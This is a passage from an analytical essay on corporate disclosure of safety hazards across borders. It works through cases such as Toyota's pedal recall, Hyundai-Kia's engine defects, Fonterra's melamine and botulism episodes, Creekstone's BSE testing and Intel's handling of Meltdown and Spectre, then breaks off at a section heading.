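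The duty also covers any "other safety campaign", so a firm can't escape it by avoiding the word "recall". Firestone's witnesses had insisted that Ford's replacement of tires in Saudi Arabia was a customer satisfaction measure, unrelated to any defect. A firm could still argue today that it was replacing parts out of goodwill and not for safety, but this would be hard to argue if its own dealer had written, as the Saudi dealer did, to ask whether somebody had to die before the companies acted.

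Hollings thought such a rule would have alerted the government at least two years earlier. One year is more accurate, since Ford hadn't replaced any tyres in the Gulf before the summer of 1999. A year would still have been useful, because NHTSA opened its investigation only in May 2000, after a Houston television station reported on the accidents.

The memo also suggests that a foreign-recall reporting rule could backfire, as it did in the two-market example. Firestone's lawyers saw having to notify the US government as a reason not to warn Saudi owners, and the TREAD Act made that notification compulsory. China's 2012 rule gives firms that sell there a similar reason to hesitate. To find out whether the Act delayed recalls abroad, researchers could compare foreign recalls before and after 2002 for cars with and without a near-identical American model. If the Act did cause delays, recalls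 should have slowed only for cars with such a model.

### Toyota's sticky pedals

The American rule had been in force for about seven years when Toyota found that some of its accelerator pedals were sticking. On 29 September 2009 the company sent repair procedures to its distributors in 31 European countries and Canada. It recalled about 2.3 million vehicles in the United States in late January 2010. According to Claims Journal (2010), US officials accused Toyota of waiting at least four months to tell NHTSA about the defect, when the law allowed five business days.

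The lag test gives about as clear a result here as it can. NHTSA took the dates from Toyota's own documents, which also indicated that the company knew American owners were having the same trouble (MPR News, *U.S. Gov't says Toyota accepted record $16.4M fine*, 2010). Toyota is therefore unlikely to have thought the problem was confined to Europe. Canadian distributors also got the instructions, so climate or distance can't easily explain the lag.

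European distributors heard about the sticking pedals months before the American regulator did, but they received a repair procedure rather than a warning for the public. A Belgian mechanic would have known what to do when a customer complained, while a Belgian driver who hadn't complained might have known no more than a driver in Ohio. This doesn't show that Toyota warned Europeans and left Americans in danger.

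Toyota also gave drivers in the United States false reassurance. After a fatal crash near San Diego, it recalled eight American models because floor mats could trap the accelerator. From the autumn of 2009 until January 2010, it told customers that this recall had "addressed the root cause" of unintended acceleration. In its statement of facts, the Department of Justice calls these assurances misleading because the recall left out three models with similar designs and did nothing about the sticky pedals.

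According to the Department of Justice, these events took place amid press reports and growing scrutiny from NHTSA. Toyota had just told an anxious public that it had found the cause, and announcing a second cause would have made the first statement look careless or dishonest. This pressure was much stronger in the United States than in Europe, which could explain why Toyota was more open with its European distributors.

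A revenue motive would predict the same order, since Toyota sold more cars in the United States than in Europe. For the civil penalty, NHTSA had to show when Toyota knew about the defect and when it reported it, but not why it had waited. Toyota said it paid the $16.4 million to avoid a long dispute and possible litigation, which doesn't explain the delay. On the documents test, the record suggests that Toyota feared the American regulator and public, and is much weaker evidence of a concern about sales.

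Toyota was also slow to deal with a hazard in the United States when no other country was involved. It first responded to the problem of trapped pedals by recalling 55,000 floor mats in September 2007. It eventually recalled nearly five million vehicles for the problem, and the Department of Transportation also fined it $16.375 million over that recall. Toyota took this long even though it was already discussing the hazard with its American regulator, so it may have been reluctant to admit defects in general.

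The penalty for the sticky pedals was the largest that NHTSA had ever imposed on a car maker, but it came to only about $7 per recalled vehicle. In the recall model, a fine that small adds almost nothing to *K*, the cost of getting caught. The publicity and lawsuits presumably hurt Toyota more.

### Hyundai and Kia

Hyundai and its affiliate Kia both used an engine called the Theta II, which could fail and stall the car. Customers in their home market seem to have been the last to hear about the problem.

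| Date | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Hyundai recalls 470,000 Sonata sedans, while Kia recalls none of its cars with the same engine | |
| August 2016 | A Hyundai engineer, Kim Gwang-ho, takes his concerns to NHTSA | |
| April 2017 | Hyundai and Kia announce a larger recall | They recall 171,348 vehicles |
| May 2017 | NHTSA investigates the timing and scope of the recalls | The Transport Ministry orders a recall of 240,000 vehicles over problems that Kim reported |
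| February 2019 | | Prosecutors raid offices of Hyundai's quality division |
| November 2020 | Both firms sign settlements with NHTSA | |

Owners in South Korea therefore waited more than a year after the first American recall for their own. Fortune (2017) described the Korean fault as a similar manufacturing problem, so the delay could have an engineering explanation. If a Korean factory made the same mistake later than an American one, or in a different way, Hyundai might not have known about both in 2015.

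Kim, who had worked for Hyundai for 25 years, accused the company of covering up defects, reported it to officials in both countries and published internal documents to support his claims. Hyundai disputed his account and fired him, according to The Truth About Cars' *Company Whistleblower Behind Latest Recall of 240,000 Hyundai, Kia Vehicles* (2017). He took 32 alleged problems to the Korean authorities, and the ministry ordered a recall covering five of them. An analyst at Samsung Securities told Fortune (2017) that what Kim had said "turned out to be true". That seems too broad, since 27 allegations were still outstanding, but it was fair about the ones that had led to recalls.

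The American authorities could also reward Kim, because a programme Congress created in 2015 lets NHTSA pay car-industry whistleblowers up to 30% of the money it collects. Hyundai and Kia's penalties came to $210 million, of which they paid $81 million in cash, and NHTSA gave Kim more than $24 million, nearly the maximum. These figures come from The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million* (2021).

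Because Hyundai sold cars in the United States, a Korean employee could take Korean documents to a US regulator. In the recall model's terms, this raised the probability of detection in both countries. The case is one of the better examples of foreign sales making a firm reveal more at home, although Hyundai hardly did so willingly. Korean authorities also investigated Hyundai. A civic group complained to prosecutors in 2017 about delayed repairs, and the later raid was part of an effort to establish a timeline of the recalls, as The Truth About Cars' *Hyundai Raided in South Korea Over Theta II Engine Recall* (2019) reported.

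Even NHTSA, the stricter regulator, got slow and partial answers. It concluded that the firms had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles late and had given it inaccurate information about the defects. The Kia settlement (NHTSA, 2020) quotes an earlier record, according to which warranty and field claims were "extremely low" and no action was required. Kia disagreed with NHTSA's assertions and settled without accepting them.

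The reason given in that record is a lack of evidence, not fear of losing money. It might have been sincere, or it might have been an excuse managers used to avoid a recall. Checking would mean comparing it with Kia's warranty claims at the time, and with claims for the Hyundais that had the same engine and went back for repair.

No document in the American settlements names foreign revenue as the motive. Avoiding repair costs is a plausible motive. When Hyundai and Kia announced the April 2017 recall, one analyst thought it could cost each of them up to 250 billion won, about $220 million. Fear of losing Korean buyers is less convincing, because the firms had about two thirds of their home market and the Samsung analyst said their reputation there was already so bad that she wasn't sure it could fall much further. They could have expected to keep most of their customers whether or not they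 recalled the engines, so they had little pressure to pay for repairs.

The penalties came to about $131 per late-recalled vehicle, or $51 counting only the cash, compared with Toyota's $7. An American judge also approved a $1.3 billion settlement of class actions over the engines, about six times the regulator's penalties, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Hyundai-Kia's Billion Dollar Engine Problem that Broke the NHTSA Civil Penalty Barrier*. A firm deciding which country to tell first might therefore reasonably consider the courts before the regulators.

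In the settlements, NHTSA also required Kia to set up an American safety office under a chief safety officer, Hyundai to build an American test facility, and each firm to hire an outside auditor who reports to the agency. These changes might help if a regional office had been too weak to force a recall. Drivers in Seoul benefit only if the American staff pass on what they find.

### Cutter Biological's old clotting product

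The car makers mostly fixed a problem abroad before fixing it in the United States, or fixed it late everywhere. Cutter Biological, a division of the drug company Bayer, kept selling a dangerous product abroad after it had a safer one. The product was a clotting protein for people with haemophilia, whose blood doesn't clot properly and who need regular doses. Cutter made it from human plasma, which could carry HIV, and heated the safer version to reduce that risk.

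Bogdanich and Koli (2003), in *2 Paths of Bayer Drug in 80's*, used internal documents to reconstruct how Cutter sold the drug. Cutter introduced a safer version in late February 1984, as evidence mounted that the old one was infecting patients. For more than a year afterwards, it sold millions of dollars' worth of the old version in Asia and Latin America while selling the new one in the West. An American regulator eventually accused the company of breaking a promise to stop selling the old version.

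*Blood money*, an academic article, accuses Cutter of misrepresenting the results of its own research, so foreign buyers may have underestimated the risk. A distributor with a large stock of the old product also had a reason not to pass on bad news, so doctors and patients may have heard even less than the distributor did.

Cutter may have kept selling the old version abroad because governments were slow to approve the heated one or because doctors doubted that it worked. If slow approval was the reason, sales of the old version in each country should have stopped soon after the government there licensed the heated one. If doctors were sceptical, the files should contain letters from them asking for the old version. Neither explanation would justify hiding what Cutter knew about the risk of infection. Hospitals that could get only the old version still needed to know how dangerous it was,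 because doctors might then have saved it for serious bleeding.

*Blood money* gives a simpler motive, that Cutter had too much money tied up in the old product to destroy it. This is the only one of the four cases where the reason given is money from foreign buyers, but Cutter was selling off old stock, not protecting a large or growing market.

Suppose Aldane brought out a safer ventilator and every hospital at home switched to it, leaving $10 million of the old model that could be sold only in Brava. An honest letter to Brava's hospitals would cost Aldane the whole $10 million, even if Brava had never accounted for more than a small part of its revenue. As the old model lost value at home, Aldane would depend more on foreign buyers who didn't know about the safer one.

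Bayer's overall foreign sales would hardly reveal this, because the old clotting product was a tiny part of its business. Sales records for individual products would be far more useful. If a product's exports hold steady or rise as its domestic sales collapse, researchers should find out what the foreign buyers knew.

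## Investigations of food exporters

A food exporter can lose a whole foreign market overnight, which rarely happens to a car maker with one bad part. At 10pm on 2 August 2013, New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries began warning foreign regulators that some of the country's whey protein might contain the bacterium that causes botulism. By 8am the next day, foreign governments had suspended imports, according to *The WPC80 Incident* (2014), the report of the Government Inquiry into the Whey Protein Concentrate Contamination Incident.

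Food made up half the value of New Zealand's goods exports at the time. Fonterra, a co-operative whose farmers produced 88% of the country's milk, sold to 100 markets. Many foreign consumers barely distinguished Fonterra's safety record from New Zealand's, so bad news from one factory could hurt all the country's exporters. If firms hide hazards to protect foreign sales, that should be easier to see here than in most industries.

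The exporter's home government may depend on the same sales. When the 2013 alarm began, the New Zealand ministry's first aim was to protect consumers' health, and its second was to protect the country's reputation and keep its dairy markets open. A government with both aims might push a firm either to speak early to protect the country's reputation or to keep quiet.

### Sanlu and Fonterra, 2008

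Fonterra owned 43% of Sanlu, a Chinese dairy company, and had three directors on its board. Sanlu's suppliers had been watering down milk and adding melamine, an industrial chemical that makes the protein content look higher. The NZ Herald reported that six babies died after drinking Sanlu's formula and 296,000 fell ill.

The embassy dates below come from a wiki, SourceWatch's *Fonterra and the Chinese contaminated milk scandal*. The newspaper report and the naming of Sanlu come from Zhao and Lim's *The Unfolding Milk Formula Scandal* (2017).

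| Date in 2008 | Event | Days since Fonterra's directors learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Sanlu's board, including Fonterra's three directors, hears of the contamination | 0 |
| 14 August | Fonterra's China office mentions it to a New Zealand embassy official at a social function | 12 |
| 22 August | Fonterra tells the embassy that it has urged local officials to hold a full recall | 20 |
| 8 September | A newspaper in Gansu province reports 14 babies with kidney stones, without naming the brand | 37 |
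| 9 September | New Zealand's government tells its embassy to inform the food safety authorities in Beijing | 38 |
| 11 September | Chinese officials name Sanlu's formula, and Sanlu orders a public recall | 40 |

Sanlu had known for longer than Fonterra. Its help line had been taking calls about sick babies since March, and the Chinese government later said that the company first learned of problems in December 2007. But China was Sanlu's home market, so its silence is little evidence of how foreign sales affect disclosure. Fonterra's conduct is more relevant because China was a valuable foreign market for it.

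Fonterra said it had called for a full recall as soon as it learned of the contamination, but that Sanlu and the Chinese government controlled the timing, according to Just Food's *Fonterra knew of formula contamination six weeks ago*. Its chief executive, Andrew Ferrier, told the NZ Herald that, as a minority shareholder, Fonterra could only keep pushing Sanlu, which had to follow its own government's procedures. He thought it irresponsible for a firm to ignore the rules of a market it operated in. New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, largely supported this account, saying that local officials had refused an official recall and that their first inclination was to "put a towel over it", according to India Environment Portal's *Officials knew of tainted baby milk*.

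The Green Party asked why Fonterra hadn't gone public. In his answer, Ferrier explained why Fonterra couldn't order a recall, but not why it warned only Sanlu, local officials and, eventually, its own embassy. New Zealand's diplomats went straight to Beijing in September, and Fonterra could at least have tried to do the same in August. The delay left old stock on the shelves and gave Sanlu time to make more contaminated products. Sanlu went on making them well after 2 August, the NZ Herald reported, citing Chinese media summaries of the trial of the company's chairwoman, Tian Wenhua.

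Chinese recall procedures also can't explain what Fonterra said in New Zealand. On 8 August, six days after the board meeting, one of its Sanlu directors, Bob Major, gave the NZ Herald an upbeat interview, which the company later defended.

Tian said at her trial that she had kept production going because a director appointed by Fonterra gave her a document saying that the European Union allowed 20mg of melamine per kilogram of milk. Ferrier confirmed to the NZ Herald that a Fonterra representative had given her the document, but Fonterra insisted that it had always told Sanlu its products must contain no melamine. Tian, who faced a life sentence, had a strong motive to blame someone else, and Fonterra had a reputation to protect. Even on Fonterra's account, a document listing a permitted level was a poor way to warn Sanlu that no level was acceptable.

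Clark said her government got action by telling Beijing. It may have, but the Gansu newspaper had published its report the day before, so Beijing might soon have acted anyway. Her government was also slow. Eighteen of the 38 days between the board meeting and the order to tell Beijing came after Fonterra's clear warning to the embassy. O'Sullivan (2008), in *Embassy officials slow to call toxic alert*, criticised the diplomats for this delay. New Zealand's government owned no shares in Sanlu, so it wasn't protecting an investment, though it may have worried about offending an important trading partner.

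Fonterra had an investment to protect. In late September it wrote down its stake in Sanlu by NZ$139 million, leaving about NZ$62 million, Just Food reported. Its prospects in China were presumably worth much more than the stake's earlier value of about NZ$200 million. A firm in that position might well fear losing market access in retaliation if it embarrassed Chinese officials, particularly when the news came out only after the Beijing Olympics. But Fonterra cited procedure as its reason, and a revenue motive is inferred from what it stood to lose.

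### Traces of DCD in milk

Farmers in New Zealand used to spread dicyandiamide, or DCD, on pastures to reduce nitrate loss and help grass grow. Not long before the botulism alarm, tests found traces of it in some Fonterra products. A ministry working group that included Fonterra concluded that the residues posed no food safety risk. Even so, manufacturers had stopped making and selling DCD for pasture by January 2013, with Fonterra's support.

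Despite the reassurance, the *Wall Street Journal* headline "Milk scare hits dairy power New Zealand" alarmed buyers around the world. Fonterra increased its testing at outside laboratories tenfold and hurriedly made plans to protect its sales and reputation.

The Government Inquiry counts DCD among the cases in which Fonterra's staff failed to report a problem to senior managers or regulators, or reported it too late. Such a delay is much less serious than the one over melamine, because nobody was in danger. Announcing a harmless residue could also lead to import bans that make no one safer, which is an argument for waiting. But if foreign buyers learn that a company knew about a chemical in its milk and said nothing, they have less reason to believe its claim that the chemical is harmless.

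Fonterra gave up DCD partly because it thought further use could tarnish the country's reputation for safe food, and partly because consumers were becoming less willing to accept any foreign residue. Concern for foreign markets therefore influenced its decision to stop using the chemical, but that doesn't show why the news came out when it did.

### The botulism alarm

The Government Inquiry found that Fonterra was late to disclose a hazard in August 2013, although the disclosure had seemed quick. Fonterra had a positive laboratory result on 31 July and told the ministry at midday on 2 August. The ministry told the public about twelve hours later.

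In May 2012 a Fonterra factory reprocessed a batch of whey protein concentrate to remove fragments of a broken torch, using pipes and hoses that staff hadn't cleaned properly. Fonterra sold nearly 38 tonnes of the powder. In March 2013, tests at its Australian plant found high levels of clostridia, a family of mostly harmless bacteria that includes the one that causes botulism.

| Starting point | Time until Fonterra told the ministry |
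|---|---|
| 21 June: a manager approves "toxin testing" | 42 days |
| 24 July: a team of managers meets to handle the problem | 9 days |
| 31 July: injected mice show signs of botulism | 2 days |

The law required companies to report an unfit product within 24 hours of learning about it. Fonterra later pleaded guilty to four charges, including late notification, and was fined NZ$300,000, a trivial sum for a company with annual production worth NZ$22 billion. The inquiry thought Fonterra should have told the ministry or its auditor by 24 July at the latest, and possibly as early as 21 June.

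Confusion caused some of the delay. The manager who approved the tests didn't realise they were for botulism, because the only mention of it came at the end of a three-page paper. Her staff assumed she had told her superiors. No one traced the powder, since each team thought another was doing it.

Once senior managers understood the problem, they made more deliberate choices. On 26 July, one of them argued that the mouse test was unnecessary because botulism was almost unheard of in dairy powder. The others decided to go ahead because a sick baby, however unlikely, could "kill the company". They put Fonterra's own stock on hold but chose not to contact customers until the results arrived. The danger to the business therefore led them to investigate, but not to warn anyone while they waited.

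After the positive result, Fonterra's managers chose to call customers before the ministry, even if that meant missing the legal deadline. They did this because they thought it was courteous, they didn't want the ministry's response to surprise their customers, and only the customers knew where the products had gone. They also didn't trust the ministry to respond in proportion. The inquiry suggests this distrust may have been related to the DCD affair. It is uncertain exactly when the customers were told, and the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Reply Submission to the Government Inquiry into the WPC Contamination* (2014) points out that Fonterra's account was inconsistent on this.

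Foreign customers may therefore have heard about the problem before the home regulator did, as the economic models predict for large buyers. But Fonterra needed these customers' help to find the powder, so it might have called them first even if they had been small.

When Fonterra did tell the ministry, it exaggerated the laboratory's finding. The draft report described the bacteria as "likely" to be the dangerous kind and didn't rule out close relatives, but Fonterra told the ministry that the result was "confirmed". Its executives had heard, wrongly, that all three mice in the second test had died. On 28 August the ministry announced that American laboratories had identified the bacteria as a harmless species.

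By then Danone, the French food company, had recalled 7.5 million cans and pouches of infant formula. The recalls covered parts of Asia and the Middle East, according to The Western Producer's *New Zealand government, Fonterra ill-prepared for 2013 dairy recall*. Some countries closed their borders to certain New Zealand dairy products, and others demanded extra tests. Exporters had shipments rejected, payments withheld and orders cancelled. Danone and Fonterra were in litigation when the inquiry reported in November 2014.

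### What an early warning costs

The inquiry concluded that an earlier warning would have been cheaper, so an exporter would be wrong to conclude from this case that it should wait until it is certain. In late May, Danone's subsidiary in Auckland had only just begun using the suspect ingredient and could have set its output aside, which would probably have avoided a consumer recall.

Whether a firm discloses a possible danger depends largely on whether it can warn a regulator without setting off a border closure. Suppose Aldane thinks there is a 5% chance that its ventilator valve is dangerous, and a laboratory will know for certain in two weeks. A public warning now would cost it $20 million. If it waits and the valve is dangerous, it will pay that $20 million plus another $100 million for the delay, so the expected cost of waiting is $6 million. Telling its regulator privately would cost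 $1 million now, plus a 5% chance of the $20 million, for an expected cost of $2 million.

Aldane would therefore talk to the regulator. But if the regulator had to pass every early notice to foreign governments, and they closed their borders at once, telling the regulator privately would also cost Aldane $20 million, and it would wait. So governments that close their borders as soon as they receive a warning may get warnings later.

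In April 2014, Fonterra privately told the ministry about a possible contamination while it waited for test results. They planned what to do if the results were bad, but the results were fine. Private disclosure can leave customers using a product that turns out to be dangerous, so it matters a great deal whether the firm stops shipments in the meantime.

Firms may also learn from the case to avoid testing. The laboratory charged only NZ$7,500 for the tests that set off the alarm. The inquiry advised companies to consider the consequences of a positive result before approving an unusual test, and Fonterra now requires two managers to approve one. This should prevent another accidental botulism test, but it also gives managers a chance to avoid learning about a possible hazard, a risk identified in Polinsky and Shavell's model of compulsory disclosure.

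### Creekstone Farms

Creekstone Farms, a beef company in Kansas, wanted to run more tests for bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, than the US government would allow. People who eat infected beef can develop a fatal brain disease. In December 2003, a cow in Washington State tested positive for BSE. Most countries quickly banned American beef, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Testing of Mad Cow Disease*. They included Japan, South Korea and Mexico, three of the four largest importers of American beef.

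Creekstone said it was losing $200,000 a day. It decided to test all of the roughly 300,000 cattle it slaughtered each year to reassure foreign buyers as well as Americans. If it lost that much every day of the year and testing recovered all of it, the tests would have paid for themselves at any price below about $240 an animal.

The US Department of Agriculture refused in 2004 to let Creekstone Farms buy the test kits. It also rejected a plan to run the tests through a state university's programme. Creekstone claimed in its lawsuit that the department had threatened it with criminal prosecution if it went ahead.

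The scientific objection to testing young cattle for BSE was strong. According to the D.C. Circuit's 2008 ruling in *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. Department of Agriculture*, BSE takes two to eight years to produce symptoms, five on average, and the rapid test detects it only in the last two or three months before they appear. A calf infected at birth would typically test negative until it was more than four and a half years old, but most American cattle are slaughtered before they are two. The department concluded that testing healthy young cattle had no food safety value and would probably produce false negatives. It thought the test was useful only for animals with suspicious symptoms.

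The USDA also told Creekstone that private BSE testing for marketing purposes was inconsistent with the department's duty to maintain confidence in American beef at home and abroad. Dairy Herd Management's *Court rules USDA can block BSE testing* reported that larger meat packers opposed the testing too. Like the department, they argued that it would give buyers false assurance, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *USDA Can Block “Mad Cow” Testing*.

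The packers may have believed this, but they also had an interest in saying it. In the unravelling model, once one firm publishes its results, buyers become suspicious of firms that don't. If Japanese buyers had started asking for tested beef, every packer that wanted to sell to them might have had to pay for tests. The result would have been worse than in the model, because nearly all the young cattle would have passed whether or not they were infected. Buyers would have rewarded the firms that tested without learning much about which beef was safe.

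But the department could have dealt with a misleading test less drastically, by letting Creekstone run it and requiring the company to tell buyers how little a negative result meant.

The appeal court sided with the department by two votes to one. The dispute was about a 1913 law covering products for the "treatment" of domestic animals, which Congress passed after farmers had bought useless serum for their pigs. A lower court had ruled that a test on a dead animal for an incurable disease couldn't be treatment. The appeal court answered that the department's rules defined treatment to include diagnosis, and that the test diagnosed BSE and helped officials to control its spread. Judge Henderson, who wrote the main opinion, also accepted that the department could restrict how people used such products, partly because Congress had left the department's rule on this unchanged when it amended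 the law in 1985.

Judge Rogers saw no need to decide that point. She relied on the narrower argument that the department could attach conditions to the permit to import the kits from France. Chief Judge Sentelle dissented. He thought the department had exceeded its powers, and that Creekstone only wanted to show foreign buyers that its beef was as well tested as their own.

The D.C. Circuit decided only that the department had the power to stop Creekstone. It sent the question of whether stopping the company was reasonable back to the lower court. The ruling therefore didn't endorse the department's scientific case, although that case was good.

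Creekstone is the clearest example here of foreign sales making a firm want to reveal more. It fits the statistical finding that firms doing more business in the United States publish more, but Creekstone's demanding buyers were outside the United States, and the American government blocked its effort to disclose more.

### Proof before the sale

Creekstone's buyers could refuse its beef until they were satisfied with it. Parents who bought Sanlu's formula couldn't test it and had no reason to ask about its safety, so the company faced a penalty only if somebody later discovered the melamine, as in the recall model. When a buyer won't pay without proof, a firm that stays silent loses the sale, whatever the chance of detection. The firm then has a reason to disclose a good result and can't save the sale by hiding a bad one.

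Two Fonterra plants used the same contaminated powder that led to the botulism alarm. Danone required a clostridia test on what it bought from the Australian plant, and that test revealed the contamination. The plant at Waitoa in New Zealand didn't require the test for the powder and used it in three orders without noticing anything wrong. Only one plant's contamination was detected because the testing specifications differed, not because of how much of Fonterra's revenue came from abroad.

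Danone got the test it required, but Fonterra didn't warn it about the underlying problem until August. Fonterra kept back the batches with the highest readings and supplied the ones below the limit, which also contained the contaminated powder. A buyer that wants to hear about such problems has to ask about failed tests and unusual repairs as well as requiring a passing result.

Creekstone expected nearly all its cattle to pass, so it was asking permission to publish good news, whereas Fonterra had bad news each time. Comparing the two therefore does not show that Creekstone was more honest. Its response to an animal testing positive, which might have closed its markets again, would have been better evidence of its openness.

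Home governments also behaved differently, even within one country. In 2008, New Zealand's officials took 18 days after Fonterra's clear warning to tell Beijing about Sanlu. In 2013, they took only twelve hours to tell the public about botulism, although far more exports were at risk. In the 2013 case they had legal authority over the manufacturer, and formula that New Zealand parents were buying might have been contaminated, whereas the babies at risk in 2008 were in China. Testing whether an exporting country would act as quickly to protect only foreigners would require a hazard in food that it sold abroad but didn't eat at home.

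## Security flaws: which customers and governments were told first

Telling the public about a bad car part or contaminated milk usually makes people safer, but announcing a flaw in software or a computer chip can put them in more danger at first, because attackers read the announcement too. Technology firms therefore try to keep a new flaw secret until a fix is ready, and tell only a few outsiders before then. A long notification lag and selective disclosure are normal here, though they would look suspicious in a car maker. The firm's choice of whom to tell early matters more. It might choose the companies that can help build a fix, its biggest customers, or a government that can shut it out of a market.

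### From private report to public notice

Specialists call the usual procedure coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw, often a researcher at another firm, reports it privately to the product's maker. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps the details private until the patch is out, an arrangement called an embargo. The maker then releases the patch and publishes a notice, and users install the update.

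People who find security flaws often set a deadline for disclosure. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, normally gives makers 90 days before it publishes what it found. In the recall model, a deadline like this raises the detection probability almost to one, so a maker gains little by hoping nobody will notice the flaw. The maker can still choose whom to tell before the deadline.

When a maker can't deliver a fix alone, it has to tell other companies early. Intel mainly sells chips, not finished computers, so it needs computer makers and cloud companies to get updates to users. But every extra firm makes a leak more likely. If each firm had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten firms and about 63% with a hundred. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, notes that embargoes may be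 impractical when many parties need to act.

### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017 Project Zero told Intel about the flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre, which could expose private data on millions of computers. Project Zero also told the chip firms Arm and AMD, SC Magazine reported. Most of the dates below come from Intel's (2018) letter to leaders of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Arm's date comes from its marketing chief's testimony, reported in Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

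| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Project Zero tells the chip makers |
| Within 10 days of learning | Arm tells some of its customers |
| June and July 2017 | Intel confirms the flaws |
| Once fixes are well advanced | Intel tells some computer makers and cloud companies |
| 3 January 2018 | The news breaks, and US government cybersecurity officials learn of the flaws from it |
| 9 January 2018 | Planned date of publication |

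Intel wouldn't say which customers it had told early. *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, named the Chinese computer maker Lenovo as one of them. It also cited a person familiar with Alibaba who said that Alibaba had heard early. Senator John Thune later said that Huawei had also known before the flaw was public, according to MeriTalk, though Huawei may have heard from Arm, which was telling its own customers. The White House's top cybersecurity official said that the National Security Agency hadn't known.

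Senator Bill Nelson complained that Intel had notified customers, including Chinese ones, seven months before it told the public (Bay News 9, 2018). He probably overstated the head start, because Intel first worked with a small core group and brought in other customers later. Alibaba declined to say when it heard, and Lenovo said only that it had worked with its partners ahead of 3 January. The two companies could have known six months before the American government did, or only a few weeks before.

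It is also unclear whether the Chinese government learned about the flaws. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, thought it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew of Intel's conversations with Chinese firms, because Chinese officials monitor such communications. Alibaba called the idea that it had shared the information with the government "speculative and baseless", and security researchers had no evidence that anyone had misused it.

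### Intel's defence

Intel told Congress that it had followed accepted practice and informed only companies that could help protect users. It had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws, and it judged the risk to industrial control systems low. It believed that telling more people would have made a leak more likely without speeding up the fixes. It had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the news got out first.

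American officials heard about the flaws from journalists because of the leak, but the leak doesn't explain why Intel hadn't told them in the six months before 3 January.

Intel said the standards it had followed included a guide from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which helps firms coordinate disclosures. The centre learned of the flaws only from the public announcement. Its senior vulnerability analyst, Art Manion, told senators that officials had probably heard too late, and that he was "stumped" about why the companies hadn't followed their usual practice of informing the government promptly.

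No one seems to have been responsible for telling officials about the flaws. Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote that it had left the decision about telling them to the chip makers, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. Arm's witness said that the complexity of the flaws had made this an unprecedented event, but that complexity explains slow engineering better than it explains the failure to notify officials.

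Early notice might have improved the official advice. The Department of Homeland Security's emergency team first linked to an advisory saying only a new chip would fully remove the flaws, and later told people to install patches instead.

### Large customers or useful ones

Intel's list seems to have followed size more closely than nationality. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could announce soon after the leak that their cloud customers were largely protected. Smaller American cloud companies could not give that assurance so soon. Joyent, a US-based firm owned by Samsung, was still rushing to respond weeks later, and DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January. The economic models predict this pattern if big buyers bargain for notice.

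If Intel's defence is true, it would have warned nearly the same companies, because a warning to Amazon protects far more users than a warning to Joyent, for about the same risk of a leak. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to examine firms that could help with a fix but bought little, and large buyers that couldn't help. Microsoft told several antivirus makers some weeks before publication, according to Digital Trends, and they are unlikely to have been among its largest customers. The US government buys many computers but doesn't write fixes for Intel's chips, and it received no warning. Both examples favour the technical explanation, though the government mostly buys Intel's chips inside other firms' computers, so Intel might not have considered it an important customer.

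Leaving out small firms also created safety risks. Thune and his House counterpart, Greg Walden, wrote that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*.

Foreign sales could have affected Intel's silence towards Washington in a less obvious way. Intelligence agencies can use an unpatched flaw for spying, so a firm that sells chips worldwide might worry about how foreign buyers would react if it told American officials first. Briefing all governments at about the same time would avoid that concern. This motive is only a guess, since Intel didn't mention it to Congress. Nellis (2018), in *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*, reported a different reason, that hackers hadn't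 exploited the flaws.

At the July 2018 hearing, Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring government suppliers to report flaws promptly. Thune preferred that the companies change their practice voluntarily.

### China's two-day rule

In July 2021, three Chinese government agencies issued rules that made it compulsory to report security flaws in "network products", a term that covers both hardware and software. The rules took effect that September. According to Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a firm that provides such a product must check a suspected flaw immediately and report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It must also alert the makers of any faulty component, and warn users if they need to take action.

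The two-day deadline applies even if no patch is ready. Researchers generally can't publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, and they can't give unpublished details to anyone overseas except the maker.

The law firm Linklaters says the duty to report flaws covers the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies, and it expects multinationals to have trouble complying with both the two-day deadline and US export rules. Sources differ on how far the duty extends beyond a firm's own products. Duan and Xie apply the deadline only to product providers. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* applies it to network operators too, and Cary and Del Rosso (2023) write in *Sleight of hand* that firms must also report flaws in products they use.

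The largest fine for a product provider is 500,000 yuan, which was less than $80,000 when the rules took effect, and it applies only if the firm refuses to correct itself or causes serious harm. A multinational would hardly notice that amount, so if such firms comply out of fear, they are probably more afraid of annoying the ministry than of the fine. The person directly in charge can also be fined up to 100,000 yuan, so a manager in Shanghai might care more about the deadline than head office does.

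According to Cary and Del Rosso, the ministry has to share the reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team, which runs its own database. They found that organisations with access to that database include a known contractor for the Chinese military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service.

If the ministry gives them access, Chinese security firms could also use the reports defensively, to detect attacks before a patch exists. The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* describes official concern that foreign adversaries could use flaws against China.

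Some evidence suggests that Chinese hackers benefit from the rule. In 2022 Microsoft reported that groups based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and it called the rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The hackers might also have found more flaws on their own.

### Which foreign firms comply

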